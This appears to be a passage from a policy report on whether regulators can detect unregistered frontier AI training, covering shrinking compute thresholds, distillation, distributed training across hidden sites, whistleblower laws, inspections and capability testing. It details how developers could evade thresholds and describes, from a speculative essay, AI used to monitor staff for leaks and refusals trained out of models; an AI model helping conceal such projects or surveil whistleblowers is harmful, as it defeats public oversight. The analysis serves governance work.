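Every method described so far works better on a large training run than on a small one. But developers can train equally capable models with smaller runs as they learn to get more from each operation, or by starting from a model that somebody else has trained. They can also divide a large run among sites that are each too small to attract attention.

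### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

Better training methods and better data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses more and more models at that level. The thirty-person company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for notification. If compute needs fall by a factor of three each year, a rival who starts eight months later can match its model with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP and would not have to notify the regulator.

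Researchers disagree widely about the rate. The usual figure, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that this figure covers 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI also produced the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, and it favours halting the riskiest AI development.

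A higher estimate, about six times a year, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI models become too easy within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare. The researchers put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. With capability on one scale, the researchers could estimate how much less compute newer models need for the same result. Their range is a factor of 1 (no gain) to 50.

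MIRI's own estimate is that the compute needed to match a capability level somebody had already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. For each capability level, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement gives about 60. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted rates near the lower end as the fall in compute needed for a given test score, but thought they overstated real progress.

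Most unregistered developers would be catching up, so this measure is the most relevant of the three, but it has the least data behind it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that lines of this kind are often fitted to only a handful of models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd rates such as 30,000 times a year. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates the gains. Estimates in the pre-training literature, including their error bars, range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The article's own guess is about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

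These differences matter a great deal over a few years. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, it needs 10^26 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long the training would take on 100 H100s, a cluster too small for satellites to pick out, at the usual 40% efficiency.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after four years | Time on 100 H100s |
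|---|---|---|---|
| None | For comparison | 10^26 | 79 years |
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.2 × 10^24 | About a year |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 8 × 10^22 | 22 days |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^22 | 3 days |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.5 × 10^21 | 11 hours |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 8 × 10^18 | 3 minutes |

The bottom row extends a rate from a short period of unusually fast progress, so it is not a credible forecast. The rows above it may also be too pessimistic for a regulator, because some improvements help mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern model design with an older one. According to Epoch AI's account, the modern design was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds, developers with small clusters gain less from algorithmic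 progress than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the pattern to runs 100,000 times larger.

AI systems that help with AI research could also speed up the gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this feedback and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, and this rate accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

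A legislature can respond by lowering the threshold. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments trying to prevent dangerous models would have to do this and also monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model. Lower thresholds also cover more harmless work. Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to cover small but dangerous models would disrupt a lot of academic and business computing.

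The largest training runs keep growing, so the EU's threshold covers more models from large companies every year. Some experts have therefore recommended raising it to 10^26. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. Barnett's treaty would instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient, and inspectors would interview researchers about their work. No country regulates AI research this way, and the proposal is much more intrusive than registration.

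Even a well-chosen training threshold doesn't count the compute developers use after training, when they let a model work longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this the dominant way of making frontier AI more capable today. A modest model can gain abilities this way without further training. Barnett notes that if dangerous abilities require a lot of this compute, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and a regulator could monitor those clusters.

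### Starting from somebody else's model

Fine-tuning an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to research that Ansari cites. For an open-weight model trained with 10^26 FLOP, fine-tuning would usually take less than 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 29 days. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

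Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Typical fine-tuning uses less than a thirtieth of that threshold. The rule spares thousands of companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but a developer could also add a dangerous ability to a powerful open model without having to tell the Commission.

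How capable the resulting system is depends on how good the available open models are. Epoch AI mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months while using less training compute. DeepSeek published its model's weights, so anyone could start from that model. This suggests that a newcomer can begin not far behind the leading laboratories, though one case doesn't establish how large the gap usually is.

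Distillation is useful when a developer can't get the stronger model's weights. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains a new model on them. The new model needs much less compute because it learns from worked examples instead of raw text. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the stronger model's performance with 3% of the compute. DistilBERT was a small language model, and the ratio may not hold for a frontier model with a much wider range of abilities.

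Ansari describes how a company could avoid a threshold through distillation, by training a large teacher model above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a smaller student model that falls below. This works where the duty begins only when a model is released. The teacher itself would count in California and New York. Whether it would count in the EU depends on whether the Act covers internal models.

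A developer who distils another company's model, training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher", has to send the teacher a large number of queries. The company running the teacher can see those queries and may know about the project before any regulator does. If the teacher is an open-weight model on the developer's own machines, nobody else sees them. In either case, an investigator who obtains the student could use a provenance test to look for signs of which model it was distilled from.

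### How one run can use many sites

Chips in one building exchange results after every training step, over extremely fast connections. Distributed training over the internet relies on newer methods that need far less communication. In outline, they work like this:

1. Each site holds a copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. The sites train their copies separately for a number of steps.
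3. They compress the changes they have made to the parameters and exchange them over the internet.
4. Each site applies the average of these changes and begins the next round.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that distributed training methods often reduce communication between sites by as much as a factor of 500. In one run the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Training this way is less efficient because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. The developer therefore needs more chips in total than it would in one building.

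Large companies already train across several data centres, mainly because one site can't supply enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Each of those sites is large, so a regulator can look for them the same way as any other data centre.

They reserve the word "decentralised" for runs in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in overall charge. The openly run projects of this kind have grown quickly but remain small. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributing machines trained over 40 days, most of them using consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. A standard formula estimates the compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text):

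6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The largest published run that uses the low-communication method outlined above is Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). That is enough compute to meet the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, but about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the American threshold. The run was 63% as efficient as an ordinary cluster of H100s, a good result for home internet connections. A thousand H100s in one building could do the same work in two weeks.

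A project that recruits strangers over the internet can hardly stay secret. Pluralis published a dashboard of its run and operated the service that admitted new machines, so a regulator would have a company to contact. Kryś and colleagues worry more about a future network with no company running it, which some developers say they want to build. Nobody would then have a clear duty to register, and no single person could switch the run off.

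### Making secret distributed training harder

A concealed run would differ from these projects because one developer would own or control all the sites. Rahman estimates from a simulation that sites below the 16-H100 limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty draft could together exceed the EU's compute threshold with about $31 million of hardware. By the same estimate, exceeding the American threshold, which is ten times as high, would take hardware costing about $3.8 billion, more than 120 times as much.

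The exact costs are uncertain because Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, then extended the results to much larger runs. The finding that such runs could cross the thresholds is more certain than the costs. But an efficient developer with a single data centre would need only about a fifth of the compute to match the model from the distributed run at the American threshold.

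Rahman also lets the run take up to about two years. He uses a formula for the longest run worth starting,

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. If a developer takes longer than T, a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. At today's rates T is about four and a half months. Two years makes sense only under a treaty that has slowed progress. A developer racing against today's laboratories would need more chips at once, and so more sites to hide.

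**The memory limit.** Rahman's main proposal is to count memory as well as computing power when deciding which clusters must register. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A site can fill up with them and stay under a limit on computing power while holding a much larger model than 16 H100s could. Rahman would therefore also require registration above

16 chips × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

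of the fast memory attached to AI chips. This would reduce the largest model that an unregistered site could train by itself from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer could settle for a smaller model, which improves less and less as training continues. It could also split a larger model between sites, but they would then have to exchange intermediate results constantly over slow connections.

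Rahman estimates that a developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a run at the EU's threshold would cost about 50% more. That increase would raise the price from $31 million to about $46 million, which would not stop a well-funded company. An earlier summary, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), said the limit would nearly double the cost.

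The number of sites probably matters more. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of discovery during the run, independently of the others. With 100 sites, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 500 sites, it is more than 99%. The 1% is invented, and the real risks would not be independent, since one careful team might set up every site the same way. But the example shows why a modest rise in cost could come with a large rise in the risk of discovery.

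The limit exists only as an amendment to a proposed treaty. Rahman expects it to place little burden on others, because a server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, well below the limit. That will change as chips improve. By Rahman's figures, eight chips from Nvidia's newer GB200 generation have 1,536 GB of memory and more computing power than 16 H100s, so they would exceed both limits. A fixed hardware limit covers more ordinary equipment each year, while the models that can be trained without reaching a fixed compute limit become more capable.

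**Chip tracking.** A chip registry is especially useful against distributed training because the developer needs more chips in total. The weak point is again the existing stock, because newer training methods can combine different types of chip. A developer could therefore add old, unregistered chips to new ones it has declared.

Rahman also discusses chips that would communicate at high speed only with an approved group of chips. These chips do not exist yet, and they might do little against training methods designed for slow connections. Ansari quotes other researchers who doubt the value of network restrictions for this reason.

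**Inspections and informants.** Inspectors who find one site may find records or connections that lead to the rest. But some training methods keep working when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. He cites the precedent of nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, which he puts at 18 a year. That quota would be far too small for a random search, so inspectors would need good leads. Some could come from the people who install and repair the equipment, since hundreds of sites need many more of these workers than a single building does.

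Rahman rates each measure by how well it would work against private developers and against governments. These are his judgements rather than test results.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
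| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |

Barnett is slightly more hopeful about internet providers and suggests asking them to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but concedes that a competent developer might disguise these patterns. Rahman makes a strong case against relying on this method. The traffic would be encrypted, and each site would need no more bandwidth than many households have.

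### Can compute thresholds last?

The usual case for regulating AI through compute is that chips, unlike data or software, are "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" (*Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence*). Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects this premise in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024). He argues that AI is just a collection of uses of ordinary computers, networks, data and software, and that no clear line separates governing AI from governing all of these. The abstract of a later article, which appears in The Living Library's *It's just distributed computing*, concludes that governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would regulate particular applications instead.

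Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and accepts part of it. He writes that if distributed training keeps improving, regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade. But Mueller's alternative, rules for applications, would not bring the thirty-person company's model to anyone's attention, because the company has no product for a regulator of medical or financial software to examine.

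The best reply to Mueller is that a regulator doesn't need total control. Ansari, writing about owners who tamper with their chips, argues that protection is good enough against companies if cheating costs more than complying, and against governments if cheating leaves evidence. The same reasoning applies to hidden training. Rahman admits that the memory limit would not make evasion impossible, but values it because it would make evasion more expensive and involve more people who might talk.

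This reply is fairly convincing for the laws described earlier. New York asks a large developer for a truthful statement and a share of the office's costs, and few companies would run hundreds of secret sites to avoid that. Under a ban, though, a developer could comply only by giving up the project, so the extra hardware might seem worth buying, and a government might not care about the cost.

The reply also assumes that serious violations will still require a lot of compute. If compute needs fall threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will still take more than twice Covenant-72B's compute in four years, and a secret run of that size would carry some risk. If they fall sixfold a year, it will take only about three times the compute that contributors to Pluralis-8B supplied from home. Tracking every group of chips capable of that smaller run would come close to the total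 control that Mueller describes.

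## Would people or records reveal it?

A site too small for satellites to pick out still needs people. Besides its own staff, the thirty-person company has dealt with the distributor that sold it chips, the electricians who wired the building, the technicians who replace failed parts, and the investors and bank that handled the money. Any of them could talk to a regulator, and most leave records even if they never talk.

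These witnesses know different things. An electrician may know that a building draws 5 MW but not what the machines compute. An engineer on the training team knows roughly how much compute the model took, but may assume that a lawyer has handled the notification. Once the EU and New York have published their lists, a suspicious engineer can check them.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, partly because governments have long used both, and partly because people can confirm many kinds of claim, from how a developer works to how many chips a factory makes. But a regulator can't interview the staff of a developer it doesn't know about, so someone who knows about an unregistered project usually has to come forward first.

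### Where an insider can report

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online channel for insiders. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from anyone with a professional connection to a provider of such models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers as examples. Insiders can write anonymously in any EU language and attach documents, and officials can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning their identities. AP reported that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began.

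An employee of an unregistered developer can use the channel, because the Commission doesn't require the provider to have notified anyone. The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive separately forbids retaliation. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, it protects suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as current staff. This protection has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). The directive requires reasonable grounds for a report, not proof, so an engineer in Munich would probably keep the protection even if a court later decided that the AI Act didn't cover the company's in-house model.

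American whistleblower protection is patchier. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while the laws for private employees cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws, with the exception of New York's, protect only people who report a breach of the law. This is a serious gap because an unregistered developer may not have broken any law.

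California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers, but only those employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. A warning about danger qualifies only if the possible harm is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself. Their protection depends on how much compute the employer used, whether or not it has declared anything. A safety engineer at an undeclared company that used 2 × 10^26 operations could qualify, but the thirty-person company used a tenth of that, so its safety engineers could not.

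The bill that would help most is the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It covers current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, regardless of its compute or registration. They could report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or an employer's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages, and workers could not waive these rights in an employment contract. But the bill refers to federal law, so failing to file with New York would not by itself count as a violation. To be protected, the engineer would need to reasonably believe that the employer was ignoring a danger.

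The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to speed it through the Senate in September. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | An engineer at the thirty-person company |
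|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Staff, contractors, suppliers, applicants, former workers | Breaches of the AI Act | Probably protected in Munich |
| California SB 53 | Safety staff of frontier developers | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | Not protected, because the run was too small |
| Most other state laws | Employees | Breaches of the law | Not protected if the company broke no law |
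| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Federal violations, security lapses, unaddressed danger | Would be protected when reporting a danger |

### Should a regulator pay for tips?

Even with legal protection, an insider can lose a lot of money. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Most people would find such a risk hard to take, and a reward would make them more likely to take it.

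The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the best-known reward scheme. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2016 in which three insiders revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The firm paid $415 million to settle, and the three received 20% of that, or $83 million.

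*Whistleblowers Welcomed* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the scheme has produced over $6.3 billion in sanctions and over $2.2 billion in awards. These figures don't quite fit together, because awards are capped at 30%, and 30% of $6.3 billion is only $1.9 billion. They may cover different periods, or some awards may relate to money that other agencies collected. Still, paid insiders clearly bring the SEC valuable cases. We can't tell from the totals how many of those cases the SEC would have found anyway, or how much fraud it still misses.

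An award set as a percentage of the fine only works if the fine is large. To match the $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, a 10% award needs a fine of $20 million, and a 30% award needs about $6.7 million. A small laboratory might not be able to pay a fine that large, and a laboratory that has broken no law owes no fine.

A fixed payment would avoid this difficulty. In October 2026 the US Justice Department began offering $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about healthcare and benefits fraud. Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026) explains that the department pays once it has filed charges and doesn't need to win a large fine first. An AI regulator could similarly pay for a tip that leads it to an undeclared training run. A payment of $30,000 might be enough to persuade a technician or a warehouse worker, though it wouldn't persuade many well-paid engineers.

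The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward tips about smuggled chips with 10–30% of the fines collected, and it passed the Senate in May 2026, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The export authorities would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The IAPS's *Issue Brief* argues that the scheme would probably pay for itself through new penalties. Without such a scheme, violations can surface slowly. According to Lawfare, the chipmaker TSMC alerted the US government only after the analysis firm TechInsights had contacted it, by which time millions of chips had gone to China. However, the bill covers only exports, not purchases within the United States.

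Rewards and easy reporting also attract weak tips. Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026) notes that distributors and business partners sometimes report export violations after a quarrel over commissions or unpaid invoices. Such reports can be true, but a regulator would have to check them before sending inspectors to the tipster's competitor.

### Putting scattered records together

If nobody talks, a regulator can still look for traces in ordinary business records. National anti-money-laundering units already do this. Banks send them reports of suspicious transactions, which they compare with company registers, police files and reports from other banks to see whether the same people keep appearing. Wasil and colleagues cite one bank's report from the early 2010s that led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and over $100 million in criminal proceeds. They suggest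 that banks could also flag large purchases of AI hardware, and that governments could compare those reports with customs data.

For the thirty-person company, the search might go like this:

1. A bank reports that a company founded two years ago has paid a server dealer about $125 million.
2. The company register lists its directors. One of them also runs a second company, which has leased an industrial building.
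3. The electricity company has a recent request for a 7 MW connection at that address.
4. Job advertisements from the second company ask for engineers who have trained models on thousands of chips.
5. Neither company is on the list of declared developers, so the regulator writes to ask what the chips are for.

None of these records would by itself justify more than a routine question. The second step matters most against a developer who is trying to hide, because shell companies can put the purchase, the lease and the payroll under three different, unfamiliar names, and investigators have to work out that all three belong to one project.

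Nobody has measured how many false leads this would produce in a search for AI developers. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 companies in a country make large payments for servers in a year. Of these, 300 also use at least 5 MW at a single address, and 60 of those advertise for people who can train models. If one of the 60 is the undeclared developer, the other 59 are false leads. They might be cloud companies, banks, drug makers or AI companies whose training runs lawfully stay below the threshold.

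A regulator could write to 60 companies in a week, but the filters that narrow the list to 60 can also remove the company it is looking for. A developer that rents its chips has no large electricity connection, and one that recruits among friends doesn't advertise jobs. The regulator could instead follow up every company that shows any two of the signs, but it would then have to question hundreds of innocent businesses.

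The law would also have to change, because banks generally report transactions they suspect are criminal, and buying servers is legal. A legislature would have to create a new reporting duty and decide how long the regulator could keep records about businesses that had done nothing wrong. The C4ADS investigation of restricted chips avoided this problem because the buyers had published their contracts, which a private company doesn't have to do.

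Authorities can also be slow to act on a good lead. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the cloud company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after the New York Times had published US intelligence findings about a former executive.

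### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq and Iran

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience of looking for secret projects that should have been declared. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks it. For decades, inspectors concentrated on declared sites.

Iraq took advantage of this. From the early 1980s it secretly developed ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, and did some of the work at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors visited regularly to check declared material. The programme went undetected for most of a decade, although thousands of people worked on it. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. An Iraqi defector described the enrichment work, and intelligence agencies had pictures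 of equipment being moved. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy and photographed trucks carrying the huge magnets used for enrichment, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme the following month.

In 1997 the IAEA's board responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. Those that do must also declare nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of key equipment such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab them for traces of uranium.

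Iran had not accepted the protocol when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at Natanz in August 2002. Construction had begun only a year or two earlier, and Western intelligence agencies reportedly already knew about the site. The group described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December, independent analysts used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant, and the head of the IAEA visited in February 2003. The IAEA reported that November that Iran had acknowledged working on the centrifuge programme behind Natanz for 18 years.

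Iran's failure to declare Natanz earlier wasn't clearly a violation. Under its arrangement with the IAEA at the time, Iran had to give the agency design information only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into the facility. The EU's AI rules have a similar weakness if the duty to notify doesn't begin until a model reaches the market.

In both countries, people supplied the decisive leads, and physical evidence then confirmed them. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA now routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. But Iraq also shows that people may stay silent even when many of them know. Its government could imprison or kill informants, which an ordinary company can't do.

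AI development differs from these programmes in several ways. A training run can finish in four months, whereas these programmes lasted for years, so an AI regulator has much less time to wait for a defector. Enrichment equipment also has few other uses, while a building full of AI chips may be used for legal work. And uranium leaves particles that are very hard to remove. Iran renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop before letting inspectors take samples in 2003, but they still found enriched uranium. An AI developer, by contrast, can delete a model from a data centre and keep a copy on a hard drive elsewhere. Without logs or a witness, an inspector who visited the next day might find only ordinary servers.

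### If AI systems do most of the work

A project that relies on AI systems for its research would need fewer people, and so have fewer potential informants. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an openly speculative essay, imagines a few senior scientists directing thousands of AI workers. The company could record everything the AI workers did and erase their memories. It could also use AI to watch the remaining staff for signs that someone planned to talk, and divide the work so that few people understood the whole project.

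How much would this reduce the chance of a tip? Suppose 30 employees and 20 outsiders know enough to report the thirty-person company, and each has a 2% chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

If AI systems replace 25 of the employees, 25 potential informants remain and the chance falls to about 40%. If the company also rents its chips and so no longer needs the 20 outsiders, the chance falls to about 10%. The 2% is invented, and Iraq's silence shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly. Still, the example suggests that suppliers and technicians would become more important as the research team shrank.

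The essay concedes that a secret project's computing and energy needs would be hard to hide, that investors usually want to see users and revenue, and that foreign spies might find out anyway. It concludes that such a project is somewhat unlikely but plausible. Its scenario involves a leading company with a very large computing budget, so the point about energy applies less to a project with 5,000 chips.

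The few people left might also not be believed, because an employee who announced that a secret model was dangerously capable could sound like yet another person exaggerating what AI can do. One commenter on the essay therefore advises whistleblowers to bring proof, such as the model's outputs, logs or internal correspondence. Friling Law warns people who report export violations to keep only evidence they lawfully hold and not to break into systems for more. If a company has divided up its work carefully, its employees may lawfully hold very little evidence.

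AI systems used as workers might refuse to take part. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, including refusing to help violate international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for systems like those of 2024, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would do little to stop a developer that trains its own AI workers, or that downloads an open-weight model and trains the refusal out of it.

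## How would a regulator find out what the system can do?

Suppose a tip leads investigators to the thirty-person company, which hands over its model's name and nothing else. Even well-known developers often publish no safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found a published safety result for only 31. Only nine of those models had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but a regulator has to test an undocumented system to learn what it can do.

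### Three levels of access

Testers who have only a public interface can do no more than customers can. They can send the system tasks, repeat them and count the successes, but the operator controls everything behind the interface. The operator can filter out dangerous requests, switch to a weaker model overnight, or close an account that looks like an inspector's. The thirty-person company has no public interface, so testers would need its cooperation or a legal power to run even these tests.

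Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines as often as they like, without the operator watching. They can also train it further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI warns that tests through the developer's interface might give different results, especially for safeguards.

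The testers checked their set-up by reproducing two scores that the developer, Z.ai, had published. An undocumented system has no published scores to check against, so a mistake in the set-up could easily make a strong model look weak.

The weights don't show how the developer used the model, but seized machines and records might. They could contain the software that gave the model its tasks, the tools it could use and the developer's own test results. Training logs would show how much compute the developer used. Usage logs could be even more valuable. If they show that the model broke into a test network, the regulator knows the model can do this, even if its own tests fail to reproduce it. But the developer may have deleted some of these records or never made them.

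| Access | What testers can establish | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the service does for an ordinary customer | Which model answers, and what the filters hide |
| Weights | What the model can do without filters or refusals, how large it is, and often which model it came from | The developer's tools and prompts, and how much compute went into training |
| Seized machines and records | How the developer ran the model, what it has already done, and the training compute | Anything deleted or stored elsewhere, and what better tools could add |

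### Why a test result is a lower bound

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Efforts to bring it out, known as elicitation, include writing good prompts, supplying tools and training the model further. Even small choices can affect scores. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that did little more than tell GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

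The choice of harness can matter far more. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, carries out its actions and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% on this test with one harness and 99.9% with another.

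In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
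|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is at least 35 points at every level. A tester who chose the Standard harness and low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that can solve almost everything in the test. Spending more would not have fixed this, because the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. The tester needed to know which features to switch on, and the developer of an unregistered system may be the only one who knows that.

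OpenAI had noticed the same effect two months earlier with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the finding. The gain may be smaller on tasks that depend less on memory than these games do.

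Regulators need both kinds of harness. To compare a newly found system with a known one, they should run both in the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a comparison that didn't do this. News outlets, including The Next Web itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the scores came from different harnesses, Sol's from the Standard one. To find out the most a system can do, regulators should use the best harness they can find or build.

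Testers will also miss abilities if they don't give the system tools. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, the model built search programs, planners and small software libraries for individual games, which a test limited to written answers would not have shown.

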